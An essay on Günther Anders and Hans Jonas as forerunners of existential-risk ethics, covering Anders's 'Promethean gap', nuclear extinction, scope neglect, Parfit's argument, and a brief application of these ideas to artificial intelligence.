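# Günther Anders and Hans Jonas as forerunners of existential-risk ethics

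## Two philosophers of technology and the field that came after them

Günther Anders (1902–1992) and Hans Jonas (1903–1993) were German-Jewish philosophers who held that modern technology had made humanity's survival depend on human choices, and that traditional ethics could not deal with this. Anders reached this conclusion in the 1950s while thinking about the atomic bomb. Jonas reached it around 1970 and considered more dangers, including pollution, overpopulation and biological engineering. Neither used the term "existential risk", which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2002. The research field that grew around the term studies many of the same questions but seldom mentions Anders or Jonas.

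### Two students of Heidegger

Anders and Jonas met in Freiburg in the 1920s, in a seminar given by Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the attempt to describe experience as it presents itself, before any theory about it). Both also studied with Martin Heidegger, then the rising star of German philosophy. Jonas saw in his friend "the aura of genius", according to the historian Enzo Traverso in *Auschwitz and Hiroshima*. He also dated Anders's sister, according to *History after Hiroshima*. Hannah Arendt, later famous as a political theorist, belonged to the same circle. She married Anders in 1929, and they divorced in 1937. She and Jonas remained friends for life, apart from a break of several years over her book on the Eichmann trial.

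Anders, originally named Günther Stern, grew up in Breslau, now Wrocław, the son of two psychologists. He took his doctorate under Husserl in 1924 and then hoped to qualify for a university post in Frankfurt with a thesis on the philosophy of music. Theodor Adorno, a young philosopher there, found the thesis too Heideggerian and musically superficial, and the plan failed. (The city of Frankfurt gave Anders its Theodor W. Adorno Prize in 1983.) He moved to Berlin and wrote for a newspaper, where he took the name Anders, German for "other", because the editor wanted a less Jewish-sounding byline.

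Anders fled to Paris in 1933 and to the United States in 1936, where he washed dishes in restaurants and worked in a Los Angeles factory, an experience he later drew on when he wrote about machines. He also lost a job translating propaganda for the Office of War Information because he refused to translate a text full of racist abuse of the Japanese. In 1950 he returned to Europe and settled in Vienna, where he lived as an independent writer and never held a professorship. In 1979 he said that the First World War, Hitler's rise to power, the genocide of the Jews and the bombing of Hiroshima had shaped him. Traverso uses the term "zero hour" for the bombing, after which, Anders thought, humanity had to reckon with its own annihilation. Anders joined the movement against nuclear weapons in the early 1950s, travelled to Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1958, and exchanged letters with Claude Eatherly,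 an American pilot who had taken part in the Hiroshima mission.

Jonas had a more orderly career than Anders, but hardly a quieter life. He came from a textile manufacturer's family in Mönchengladbach and in 1928 finished a doctorate on Gnosticism, a group of religious movements in late antiquity that regarded the material world as a place of exile. He was a Zionist, and in 1933 he left Germany for Palestine by way of England. In her foreword to Jonas's *Memoirs* (2008), the Munich bookseller Rachel Salamander recalls his vow to return only as a soldier in a victorious army. He returned in 1945 in British uniform and learned that the Nazis had murdered his mother at Auschwitz.

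The war also changed his subject. Cut off from libraries, he asked Lore Weiner, whom he married in 1943, to send him books on biology, and replied with long letters about what a living thing is. Those letters grew into *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), a philosophy of the organism. After fighting again in Israel's 1948 war, he moved to Canada and then, in 1955, to New York, where he taught at the New School for Social Research until he retired in 1976. The New School's *Hans Jonas*, a short biography, lists religion and philosophy as his main teaching subjects. He had contact with working scientists partly through his neighbours in New Rochelle, several of them mathematicians from Göttingen, and partly through the Hastings Center, an institute for medical and scientific ethics that made him a fellow in 1969.

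Anders and Jonas studied in the same seminars, went into exile from Germany, and turned against their teacher Heidegger, who joined the Nazi Party in 1933. They might well have reached similar ideas about technology independently, so similarities between their books are weak evidence that one borrowed from the other.

### The books, and an apology

Anders's main work is *The Obsolescence of the Human* (*Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*), published in two volumes in 1956 and 1980. The first contains essays on the shame people feel before their own machines, on radio and television, and on the bomb. Together the volumes collect pieces from some forty years. Anders called his method "occasional philosophy" because he started from particular events and objects rather than from a system. Between the two volumes he published his Japanese diary (1959), the Eatherly letters (1961) and *Endzeit und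 Zeitenende* (1972), a book of essays on the nuclear situation. The American magazine *Dissent* printed an English version of his thoughts on the hydrogen bomb in 1956, but most of his work long remained unavailable in English, as e-flux's *Unworldliness* notes.

Jonas first set out his position in "Technology and Responsibility", an essay published in the journal *Social Research* in 1973 and collected the next year in his *Philosophical Essays*. He developed it fully in *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979), whose central principle is that the effects of action must be compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. Jonas had taught and published in English for decades, but he went back to German for this book because he wrote faster and more exactly in his first language and felt that at his age he had no time to lose. An English version, on which he worked with David Herr, appeared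 in 1984 as *The Imperative of Responsibility*.

Karl Jaspers belongs beside them as a third philosopher. A former psychiatrist who had supervised Arendt's doctorate in Heidelberg, he gave a radio lecture on the atomic bomb in 1956 and expanded it into a book in 1958, known in English as *The Future of Mankind*. According to Bousquet's *Nuclear existentialism* (2024), Jaspers thought humanity would probably destroy itself. He argued that mutual terror might postpone the final war, but that miscalculation or desperation would eventually cause it unless states abolished war altogether. He believed no treaty or institution could achieve that without a prior moral change in individuals.

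Anders published in 1956, Jaspers spoke the same year, and Jonas followed in 1973. In *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?*, Astrid Grelz (2026) examines the letters to see whether the later two took anything from Anders, and reaches a different answer for each.

Papers in the Jonas archive at the University of Konstanz show that Jonas wrote to Anders before *Philosophical Essays* came out in 1974 to apologise that his arguments were too close to Anders's. In letters that year, Anders told Jonas that much remained to be said about technology and responsibility. He also said that, having read the book, he was proud of Jonas as a son is proud of his father, though Anders was ten months older. They continued to correspond. Archivportal-D's *Prinzip Verantwortung. Letters* lists Anders among the correspondents in a folder of letters from 1979 to 1988 about *The Imperative of Responsibility*.

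Grelz describes the apology without quoting it, so it remains unclear which arguments Jonas had in mind. The apology shows that Jonas knew Anders's position and recognised it as close to his own, but he could still have reached his own independently. In the 1974 volume, Jonas recommends a "healthy fear of our own 'Promethean' power", which may echo Anders, who had made Prometheus, the Titan who stole fire for mankind, the emblem of his whole critique. But any classically educated German would have thought of Prometheus first in this connection. Jonas was also disinclined by temperament to cite others. In her introduction to the memoirs, Lore Jonas says that people sometimes rebuked him for not mentioning earlier thinkers, and that he would reply with his friend Gershom Scholem's joke that thinking for yourself is good for you. On balance, some influence seems likely, but its extent is unknown.

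 Put plainly, Jonas probably took something from Anders, and the surviving letters do not show how much.

The evidence that Anders influenced Jaspers is weaker. Anders and Arendt stayed at Jaspers's house in Heidelberg as newlyweds, so the men had certainly talked. In April 1958 Anders asked Arendt to draw Jaspers's attention to a newspaper article Anders had written on the bomb, but Grelz finds no evidence that she did, or that Jaspers ever read *The Obsolescence of the Human*. The request also came too late to affect Jaspers's 1956 lecture, and Jaspers had already written about mankind's approaching ruin in *Man in the Modern Age*, before the bomb existed. Grelz concludes that a debt to Anders is unlikely but not impossible. Anders read Jaspers's lecture and book on the bomb and disliked both. He told Arendt that nobody would be moved by writing in that tone.

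### Existential risk

In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. This definition includes a permanent worldwide tyranny, even one that killed no one, but excludes a plague that killed a third of the world's people if the survivors could rebuild. Grelz points out that Anders, Jaspers and Jonas made a comparable distinction between the physical end of humanity and the loss of whatever makes people human. The similarity is loose, because Bostrom's definition concerns what humanity might still become, while the earlier writers feared the loss of something people already had.

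Much of the field's reasoning uses expected value, which is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one programme will certainly save five people, and another has a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving a thousand. The second has the higher expected value, ten lives against five, although it will most probably save nobody. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million has an expected value of 8,000 lives if only the eight billion or so people now alive are counted. If a trillion people who might live later are counted too, the figure rises to about a million. The result therefore depends on whether possible future people should be counted, and on how far anyone can trust the probabilities.

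*Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, a Cambridge dissertation that reads existential-risk studies alongside Heidegger, Arendt and Anders, traces the field's beginnings to Bostrom's work at Oxford in the early 2000s. By its account, researchers from many disciplines joined over the next decade and a half, and institutes devoted to the subject opened at leading universities in Europe and the United States. Its author regrets that the research draws so little on history and political theory, despite the field's claim to be interdisciplinary.

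Calling Anders and Jonas forerunners of this field can mean that they said something first, that people read them, or that they were right, and each claim needs different evidence. Anders has a weaker claim to priority than his admirers suggest. Two days after Hiroshima, Albert Camus wrote of a choice between "collective suicide" and the intelligent use of science, and in October 1945 Jean-Paul Sartre argued that humanity would from then on have to consent to its own survival every day. Bousquet discusses both texts. Any claim that Anders was original must rest on how he developed the idea over the following decades.

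Readership is easier to measure, and Jonas had far more readers than Anders. Suhrkamp puts sales of *The Imperative of Responsibility* at 200,000 copies, a remarkable number for a dense work of philosophy, and Jonas was a celebrity in West Germany in the 1980s. But according to Brandeis University's page on the *Memoirs*, when he died American specialists revered him while the wider public hardly knew him. His large German readership is therefore no evidence that anyone in Oxford had read the book.

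Whether the arguments work does not depend on when they were published or how many people bought the books, even the 200,000 who bought Jonas's. Jonas knew that his own argument was open to objection. In a passage from his memoirs that Brandeis University reproduces, he speaks of "the risk of deriving certain obligations from being", that is, of reasoning from what exists to what people ought to do. Many philosophers think no such inference can succeed.

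## Anders on the gap between what people can make and what they can imagine

Anders heard about Hiroshima on the radio and for years could not write about it. In an introduction from 1982, which the website Aphelis reproduces in part, he dates his first attempts to 1952 or 1953. He calls them hardly more than a confession that he could not imagine what "we" had produced. A few days later it occurred to him that the danger lay in this inability, because people who cannot picture what a weapon does will probably use it again. Schraube (2005), in *Torturing Things Until They Confess*, dates the basic idea to the day after the bombing, which is hard to reconcile with Anders's recollection.

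In *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956), Anders argues that people have become obsolete because their imagination, feelings and conscience change slowly while their products change fast, not because machines have replaced them. He pictures them loitering among their own devices like bewildered dinosaurs. He calls the growing distance between people and their products the Promethean gap (*prometheisches Gefälle*; the German noun means a slope or gradient).

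### Four gaps

Marxists had already noticed that ideas lag behind economic conditions. Anders took this as one case of a wider pattern in which one part of human life lags behind another, and he named four more gaps: between making and imagining, between doing and feeling, between knowledge and conscience, and between the manufactured device and the human body. People can build a hydrogen bomb but cannot picture what it would do, and they can bomb hundreds of thousands of others but cannot mourn them. They can know about a crime and go on living as if they did not, as Anders thought thousands of Germans had done with the death camps. The body lags furthest behind, because it stays much the same while the machines around it keep changing.

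In *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, an essay printed in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* in July 1957, Anders put rough numbers on this gap. A person, he wrote, can repent one murder and perhaps imagine ten, but can destroy a hundred thousand people without difficulty. These figures are rhetorical, not measured. People are normally held back by picturing a victim and feeling for him. When an act is too big to picture or feel, that restraint fails, so a huge crime can be easier to commit than a small one.

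Anders called such effects supraliminal. Psychologists call a stimulus subliminal if it is too faint to cross the threshold of awareness, and he wanted a word for things too large to get through. (In psychology "supraliminal" ordinarily means strong enough to notice, which is nearly the reverse.)

Older moralists described a struggle between duty and inclination within a single, unified person. Anders thought that even this struggle had gone. A man could work in an extermination camp and be a good father at home because the part of him that worked and the part that felt never met. Anders considered everyone alive in the 1950s an heir of that man. He said openly that he exaggerated, arguing that some things stay invisible until they are magnified, and compared his method to a microscope. His claims are therefore best read as identifying tendencies whose extent he may overstate.

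The gap between device and body gives rise to Promethean shame, the embarrassment people feel before machines that are better made than they are. Fuchs explains in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* that a person in this state prefers the product to its maker and is ashamed of not being a thing. Robert Bellafiore writes in *Compact* that people envy mass-produced objects for a kind of immortality, since an identical copy can always replace a broken one. This is the most speculative part of the book, and the argument about the bomb does not depend on it.

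### Why there was no panic

Ten years after Hiroshima, Anders found the general calm eerie. Even small omens had once set off waves of terror about the end of the world, but hardly anyone outside scientific circles panicked now that the end was technically possible. He called this apocalypse-blindness, the inability to take in that humanity might destroy itself, and he blamed it on faith in progress and on the way people work.

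Anders argued that people who believe in progress cannot conceive of a bad end. They expect history to keep improving forever, and they see nothing as really bad, only as not yet better and soon to be past. People who have given up the belief keep its habits and still look only a little way ahead. In 1956, the year 1967 counted as the future, but the year 2500 was too distant to picture, although actions taken then could already affect it.

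Anders also supposed that any generation before the eighteenth century would have been better prepared for the bomb, because it was used to fearing hell. He offers no evidence for this. People who feared divine judgement might just as easily have welcomed the end of the world, or left the outcome to God.

His account of work is more persuasive. In a large organisation, each worker handles a fragment, never sees a finished product and stops work when the siren sounds. Anders called this "medial", meaning that the worker goes along, neither quite acting nor quite being acted on. Everyone treats work as respectable whatever it produces, and being conscientious takes the place of having a conscience, so a person can help to make poison gas without feeling that the gas has anything to do with him.

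Anders used this to explain the defendants in the Nazi trials, many of whom seemed hurt or bewildered that anyone held them responsible. In the camps they had behaved as they had learned to behave at work, where an employee finishes the task in front of him and leaves its purpose to others. He added that he had no intention whatsoever of excusing them, since only chance had kept him from being one of their victims.

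Specialisation also leads people to regard some dangers as other people's business. The bomb seems to be a matter for politicians and generals. People who are not allowed to meddle soon feel no need to, as Anders puts it in the *Commandments*, and they stop being afraid because some other department is dealing with the danger. He argued that nobody, politicians included, is competent where the end of the world is at stake, so everybody has the same right to speak.

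If this account is right, people who see the whole product should be less blind than the rest. This is true of the scientists, who had seen what the bomb was and were, as Anders himself noted, the only agitated group. But the account fits President Truman badly. He knew what the weapon was for and had the authority to withhold it, yet he later told an interviewer, to Anders's disgust, that he felt no pangs of conscience.

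### The Hiroshima pilot

In 1956 Anders gave an example of someone who had tried to close the gap. He used a story from the American press about a bomber pilot who tried after the war to grasp what he had done, failed, and fled to a monastery. A year later the papers quoted the pilot as saying that he still didn't get it. The story may well have been false. In his foreword to Eatherly and Anders's *Burning Conscience* (1961), the journalist Robert Jungk recalls a rumour that one of the Hiroshima flyers had entered a monastery, but says the man had actually become director of a chocolate factory.

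On 6 August 1945, Claude Eatherly, aged twenty-six, flew the weather plane *Straight Flush* over Hiroshima and signalled to the bomber behind him that it could go ahead. According to Jungk, he had not realised what part he was playing. After the war he worked for an oil company, attempted suicide twice, forged a cheque, and held up cashiers without taking the money. He spent long periods in a veterans' hospital in Waco, Texas. Anders read about him in an American news magazine and wrote to him on 3 June 1959.

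Anders told Eatherly that technology lets people take part, like screws in a machine, in actions whose effects they cannot see and would not approve of if they could. They become "guiltlessly guilty". Eatherly's doctors regarded his remorse as an illness, but Anders thought it was a sign of health. He did not claim that it could succeed, since harming even one person is hard to come to terms with. "How should one repent 200,000?" he asked, and answered that no one can.

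Anders thought Eatherly could only keep trying to repent. He should experience every day that his repentance falls short, because nothing else could take its place or keep people from doing such a thing again. Anders contrasted him with a radar man from the *Enola Gay*, the plane that dropped the bomb, who said it was just a bigger bomb to him.

Philosophers commonly hold that a person can have a duty only to do what is possible. Anders respects this principle, since he asks Eatherly only to try to repent. Eatherly's case alone cannot show whether trying makes people less likely to take part in another atrocity.

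Eatherly may not be a good example. Bryden (1962), in *The Myth of Major Eatherly*, says that Eatherly had already had a nervous breakdown in 1943, two years before Hiroshima. Bryden also found the correspondence distasteful. Anders asked in his second letter for permission to publish, and later offered to cable Hiroshima in Eatherly's name if Eatherly would wire back the word "OK". In Bryden's view, the peace movement was using Eatherly as a cog just as the air force had. He mentions forty-two other men who flew with Eatherly and decided, based on what they knew, to obey a terrible order that seemed necessary. Bryden says that calling them automata denies that they had used their own reason.

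Bryden puts the toll at 60,000 dead and 100,000 injured, while Anders wrote of 200,000 dead. Few readers will feel the difference, which gives some support to Anders's claim that people can make more than they can imagine.

### Stretching the imagination

Nobody can unlearn how to build the bomb, so Anders concluded that imagination had to catch up with what people can make. He recommended "moral stretching exercises", deliberate attempts to picture and feel more than one is used to. His practical advice is thin. He says a person should keep telling himself what he has so far failed to imagine, as if calling across a ravine to someone slow to hear. Anders says nobody can put into words what happens after that, and he doesn't mind if readers compare it to the practices of mystics. One exercise is to greet the unborn as neighbours, since what people do now already affects them. Another is to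 make oneself afraid, which Jonas later recommended too.

Anders admits that none of this may work. Perhaps the human capacity for feeling is fixed, in which case the situation is hopeless. But the belief that it is fixed may come from laziness or from an untested theory, and people can find out only by trying. He also admits that his proposal bears an awkward resemblance to "human engineering", the effort to adapt people to machines, which he attacks earlier in the book. He replies that the engineers stretch people to fit their devices, whereas he wants people to stretch far enough to bring the devices back within their reach.

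Anders also adapted a rule from Immanuel Kant, who had told people to act only on maxims, or personal principles of action, that they could want everyone to follow. Anders applied the rule to objects, saying that people should have and use only things whose built-in maxims could become their own. A device affects people in a certain way whatever its user intends, so the user should examine it as strictly as he examines his own motives. A high official in the nuclear field may find nothing wicked when he searches his conscience, but he would if he looked at what his weapons are built to do.

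The rule is easy to apply to hydrogen bombs but harder to apply to a kitchen knife, which seems to have no single maxim, and Anders does not say who decides what a thing's maxim is. Schraube values the approach as a way of analysing technology. A car, for instance, needs petrol, spare parts, roads and refineries, and its owner has to adopt those needs. But Schraube complains that Anders moves too quickly from people to things and says little about what people experience or do with their devices.

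The second volume, from 1980, seems to reverse the rule. Anders now gives the command to act so that the maxim of your action could be that of the apparatus to which you belong. Grelz treats this as a broader version of the moral imperative, which people could meet by training their imagination. She also quotes the philosopher Konrad Paul Liessmann, who reads it as a description of the technological age, in which such a command already governs what people do more strongly than any moral law. Liessmann's reading is better because, if the sentence were advice, it would mean that people should behave like machine parts, an idea Anders had been attacking since 1956.

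### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Psychologists and economists have since tested something close to Anders's claim about feeling. In the best-known experiment, published in 1993, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what their households would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. People who were told the nets would save 2,000 birds offered about $80 on average, those told 20,000 offered about $78, and those told 200,000 offered about $88. Researchers use the term "scope neglect" for cases like this, where the size of a problem hardly affects people's response to it.

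One weakness of the study is that its questionnaire also gave the numbers as shares of the bird population, from much less than 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, so all the groups may simply have thought that few birds were involved. The economist Richard Carson reviewed surveys of this kind in 1997 and found that in most of them people did offer more money for larger benefits. However, the offers seldom rise in proportion to the benefits, which is enough for Anders's argument.

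The psychologist Paul Slovic has found similar results for human lives and calls the effect psychic numbing. In a 1997 experiment by David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and others, people thought it more worthwhile to save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp of 11,000 than in a camp of 250,000. In a 2007 study by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic, people gave about twice as much to one named hungry girl as to a cause described in statistics. But when Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated that experiment with about a thousand participants, they found no such effect, as they reported in 2023. So there is decent evidence that feelings respond weakly to numbers, but weaker evidence that one victim moves people more than many do.

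Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, used the bird study in a chapter on biases for a 2008 book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. He argued that a threat to a hundred million lives does not make people ten times as determined to stop it as a threat to ten million. He also noticed that people who would never hurt a child will say of human extinction that perhaps the species doesn't deserve to survive. Anders had mocked the same attitude half a century earlier, in a passage that *Compact* quotes, as the view that the bomb is fine "because there is no point to us anyway".

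Anders and the psychologists disagree about the cause of the problem. Anders thinks it is historical. He says people could once imagine more than they could do, and technology reversed the relation. The psychologists describe a permanent feature of the mind, which presumably would have made a medieval farmer just as indifferent to the number of birds, though no experiment can test this. The two views are more compatible than they first appear, because a fixed capacity for feeling and a growing capacity for destruction would produce the widening gap that Anders describes.

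The disagreement matters more when choosing a remedy. If divided work and faith in progress dulled people's imagination, then different work and different beliefs might sharpen it. If the limit is built in, exercises to stretch the imagination will achieve little, and people should find a way to act well without the right feelings.

### Arithmetic, and who owns the bomb

Anders distrusted arithmetic as a substitute for imagination. Someone who cannot grieve for 200,000 people can still work out that 200,000 deaths are ten times as bad as 20,000, and expected-value reasoning relies on this. But as Bellafiore explains, Anders thought that people faced with killing on an unimaginable scale retreat into cold calculation, and that this makes the killing easier. Jungk's foreword mentions the "megadeath", a unit of a million dead used in planning nuclear deterrence. Fuchs retells Anders's story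 about General MacArthur and a computer that calculated whether the United States should intervene in Korea. The computer could work only with quantities, so it counted dead people and devastated countries as profit or loss.

Such examples show that people can calculate without caring, but that is no reason for people who care to avoid calculating. Anders himself needed a number to tell Eatherly what he could not repent. A person might feel that one death is terrible and then use multiplication to work out what follows for a hundred thousand. Anders has a stronger argument if the worry is about motivation, because an official can agree on paper that a risk is enormous and still do nothing about it.

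The historian Jason Dawsey (2026) raises a political objection in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*. Anders writes about "the human" and "we", and calls it absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom-bomb problem from a proletarian one. Dawsey asks what role this leaves for capital, competition and profit, which influence what companies build and why. He also asks who is supposed to resist the rule of machines if everybody shares the failing.

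Anders did not overlook power altogether. In 1956 he listed property relations and political force, along with divided labour, among the things that deny people a say and so make them lose interest. But he gave this list only in parentheses, and in the *Commandments* he insists that those who control the bomb "too are 'we'", as incompetent as everyone else. A factory worker and a defence minister may have equally limited imaginations, but only the minister can cancel the order. Dawsey's objection therefore does not refute Anders's psychology, but it counts heavily against using it to explain why states built the bomb. Christopher John Müller, Anders's English translator, examines the same "we" in an essay in Müller and Mellor's *Utopia Inverted* (2019), where he discusses it alongside postcolonial criticism of the phrase "the human".

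### Anders in Silicon Valley

Some of Anders's recent readers apply the gap to artificial intelligence. In *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley*, Elke Schwarz (2019) observes that people describe AI as either an incredible miracle or an incredible horror, and either way as something they cannot master. She uses Promethean shame and the Promethean gap to question these stories and to refocus attention on the people who make the systems and are responsible for them. Like Anders, she wants people to exercise their moral imagination because she fears their capacity for responsibility will otherwise waste away. In a more recent podcast interview with Christopher Hobson, she said that with contemporary AI the gap has become "a steep abyss".

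A *Public Discourse* review of the English translation (2026) claims more broadly that AI and transhumanism (the project of overcoming human limits with technology) now raise the question the bomb raised first, whether humanity should continue as a species.

Bellafiore compares an engineer who releases a dangerous AI model to Eatherly in his weather plane. Employees of the leading AI companies warn that their products could destroy humanity, and they keep building them. Most observers find this absurd, he says, but it would not have surprised Anders.

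The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Eatherly understood what he had taken part in only afterwards, whereas the engineers discuss catastrophe in advance and at length. Anders could reply that talking about a danger is different from taking it in, as he said of the Germans who knew about the camps. But then it is hard to see what, other than giving up the work, could show that someone has taken a danger in. An engineer who stays because he thinks he can make the technology safer may have imagined the worst vividly and come to a different conclusion, which is much what Bryden said about the other forty-two flyers.

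## Anders on extinction as a permanent possibility

Anders thought that since 1945 people had been able to end human history, that they could never lose this ability, and that every later age would therefore live with the possibility of the end. He argued this in the bomb essay of his 1956 book, in the *Commandments* of 1957 and in the "Theses for the Atomic Age", and the three texts overlap a good deal. According to the Spanish edition, *Tesis para la Era Atómica* (2019), the "Theses" began as a handout for a two-day seminar on the moral problems of the atomic age, which Anders taught at the Free University of Berlin in February 1959, after his students asked for something to discuss. His wife Charlotte Zelka translated the "Theses" into English in 1962. She had already translated the *Commandments*, according to Aphelis, so that Anders could send them to Eatherly.

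### Killable as a whole

In *Appetite for destruction*, Van Munster and Sylvest (2019) describe how Anders revised "all men are mortal", a common example of a general truth in logic teaching. After the Holocaust it became "all men are exterminable", and after the hydrogen bomb humankind as a whole was exterminable too. The title of Ursitti (2022), *From Genus Mortalium to Mortal Genus*, describes the same change, from a species whose members die to a species that can itself die out.

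Anders also described the change in theological terms. In *Reflections on the H Bomb*, the English extract published in *Dissent* in 1956, he wrote that God had shown his omnipotence by creating the world out of nothing, and that people could now reduce it to nothing. In the "Theses" he added that this human omnipotence is also complete impotence, because those who can wipe out everyone else live within everyone else's reach.

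Anders was ahead of the facts. Bousquet points out that the bombs of 1945 could not have exterminated humanity, and that the prospect became conceivable only with thermonuclear weapons, which were a thousand times as powerful, and the large arsenals of the mid-1960s. Researchers still disagree about whether a nuclear war could kill everyone. In *The Precipice* (2020), one of the best-known books on existential risk, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war in the next century at about one in a thousand. Anders's argument requires only that extinction be possible, though, and engineered diseases might make it possible even if nuclear weapons do not.

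Anders disliked the phrase "suicide of humanity". In a passage from the 1956 book that the Spanish editors quote, he calls it an excellent alibi for the people who make and control the bomb. He argues that most of humanity never wanted or planned the bomb, and that they become guilty only if they now fail to open other people's eyes. This partly answers Dawsey's complaint about the word "we", although Anders kept using the word just as freely.

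### Why the bomb is not a means

Anders writes in the *Commandments* that a means disappears into its end, as a road disappears into its destination. The bomb does not, because its effect would be greater than any purpose its owner could have and would destroy that purpose together with the world in which people have purposes at all. Anders thought people call the bomb a weapon only because that is the easiest way to classify it. In his view it belongs to no class, so one can only say what it is not, as some theologians do with God.

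Ursitti reports Anders's formula for the bomb, *habere = adhibere*, to have is to use. A state that owns the bomb blackmails the others before it fires anything. Defenders of deterrence would say that states keep the bomb to prevent war, and that it serves this purpose as long as nobody fires it. Anders answered that nobody has ever made a thing whose only use is not to be used, and that the United States had already used this one at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In the "Theses" he also attacked the argument, which he found in both Jaspers and the Bavarian politician Franz Josef Strauss, that only the threat of annihilation could hold back totalitarianism. He said that threatening everyone with annihilation is itself totalitarian, since it turns the planet into one concentration camp with no way out.

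Anders cannot consistently hold both that the bomb is not a means and that owning it amounts to blackmail, because blackmail is a means of getting what one wants. Deterrence also explains why governments would keep building bombs when the existing ones could already kill everyone. Anders thought this absurd, since nobody can be "deader than dead", and put it down to incomprehension. But a government that expects to lose most of its missiles in a surprise attack has a reason to want more of them, however mad the general situation may be.

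The argument is much stronger against fighting an all-out nuclear war than against owning the weapons. Such a war would defeat any aim it was fought for. A deterrent can serve an aim for decades, but only if its owner seems willing to fight a war that would defeat that aim completely.

### An end with no kingdom after it

People have often expected the world to end, but nearly always so that something better could begin. In *Apocalypse without Kingdom*, an essay published in English long after his death, Anders (2019) reviews several versions of this expectation. Christians expected a catastrophe and then the kingdom of God. Communists kept this pattern, with the revolution as the catastrophe and the classless society as the kingdom. Believers in progress dropped the catastrophe and thought the kingdom was arriving all the time. Anders wanted his readers to think of a catastrophe with nothing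 after it. Hardly anyone had done this except the scientists who speculated about the heat death of the universe, a final state in which nothing more can happen. Even the nihilists of the nineteenth century, who wanted to get rid of God and values, never considered that the world might go too.

Anders thought the first Christians were the closest parallel to his own time. They expected Christ to return very soon and had to explain why he had not. They lived in what Anders calls a *Frist*, a respite with a deadline, and like opponents of the bomb, they had to keep their neighbours from taking "not yet" to mean "never". But the Christians hoped for the end and thought human sin would bring it on. Anders argued that people now are making their own end, and that the only sensible response is to prevent it. He therefore called himself and his allies "Anti-Apocalyptics", in the English wording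 that The Brooklyn Rail quotes, and said that nobody had been one before.

Some critics objected that Anders was borrowing religious words to make a political danger sound grander. He replied that it was the prophets who had spoken in metaphors, because no real threat of the end existed before 1945. His claim about the period before 1945 is not quite true, since a large enough asteroid could have ended humanity in any century. Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at about one in ten thousand per century. In 1945 people became able to cause the end themselves, and so could have a duty not to.

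### The second death of the dead

Anders believed that extinction would destroy the past as well as the future. He wrote in the *Commandments* that where nobody remembers, there is nothing left to remember, and he described the door in front of humanity as bearing the inscription "Nothing will have been". In the "Theses" he imagined an "International of Generations" that includes both grandchildren and ancestors. On this view, if the living died out, their ancestors would die a second time, permanently.

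The claim is false if taken literally. If everyone died tomorrow, it would still be true that Bach wrote the *St Matthew Passion*. Anders says only that it would be "as though" the past had never been, so he presumably means that nothing anyone did would matter to anybody any more. But nobody remembers most of the dead even now. A Bronze Age farmer died his second death long ago, and it is hard to see how human extinction could harm him further.

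The heat death raises a further difficulty that ought to have occurred to Anders. If humanity is bound to end some day, every memory will vanish however careful people are, and preventing a war this century only postpones the loss. An early extinction is worse than a late one because it cuts off future centuries of remembering.

The political scientist Hans Morgenthau made a narrower claim in 1961, which Bousquet sets out. Morgenthau argued that people without religious faith bear the thought of dying partly by choosing what to die for and partly by expecting to leave something behind, even if only a small share in their civilisation's achievements. A nuclear war would make both consolations senseless. His claim seems easier to defend because it concerns a loss to people now alive, whose lives mean less to them if nothing will come of what they do.

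Derek Parfit, an Oxford moral philosopher, instead located the loss from extinction in the future it would prevent. Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the war with survivors, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second only 80 million more. But civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so nearly all of possible human history depends on whether the last 1 per cent survive.

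Parfit was right that most people disagree with him about which difference is greater. In a study published in 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked Americans a similar question, with a catastrophe that killed 80 per cent of people instead of 99. Fewer than a quarter agreed with Parfit, but about three quarters did when told that humanity would otherwise have a very long and very good future.

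Anders would agree with Parfit that the last 1 per cent matter enormously, since a few survivors are enough to remember the rest. His reason is weaker than Parfit's, but it is interesting because it does not depend on counting people who do not yet exist. A reader who thinks that a person who is never born has lost nothing will reject much of Parfit's case, but could still accept Morgenthau's argument and might feel some of the obligation to the dead that Anders was trying to describe.

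### What nobody can unlearn

Anders warned his readers not to relax even if governments stopped testing or producing the bomb, or destroyed every bomb they had, because people would still know how to make more. He compared the blueprints to Plato's Ideas, the eternal patterns of which physical things are only copies. For Anders, the aim must therefore be to resolve never to use the bomb, rather than to get rid of it, knowing that people could use it on any day. Jaspers also thought the danger would never vanish, as did Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of nuclear deterrence who had little else in common with Anders. Schelling said that man could not get rid of his capacity for self-destruction because "he knows too much!"

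But building a bomb takes more than a blueprint. In a 1995 study based on interviews with American weapons designers, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi found that designers learn much of their craft from one another and never write it down. If a generation stopped designing bombs, the next would have to rediscover much of that knowledge. The American government faced a smaller version of this problem around 2000, when it needed more Fogbank, a secret warhead material, and found that it no longer knew how to make it.

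It did relearn the recipe after some years, so Anders was right that the knowledge can come back. But he was wrong to treat a country that would need years to build a bomb as if it already had one. Such a country cannot start a nuclear war by accident, and its neighbours have time to notice that it is building a bomb.

### The time of the end and the end of time

Anders argued that no other age can follow this one, because people cannot lose the ability to destroy themselves. He called the present age the time of the end, when the end is possible every day, and he called the catastrophe itself the end of time. People can prolong the time of the end, perhaps for ever, by preventing the catastrophe again and again, but they cannot leave this age. Even if they succeeded every time, "only today would be guaranteed, never tomorrow".

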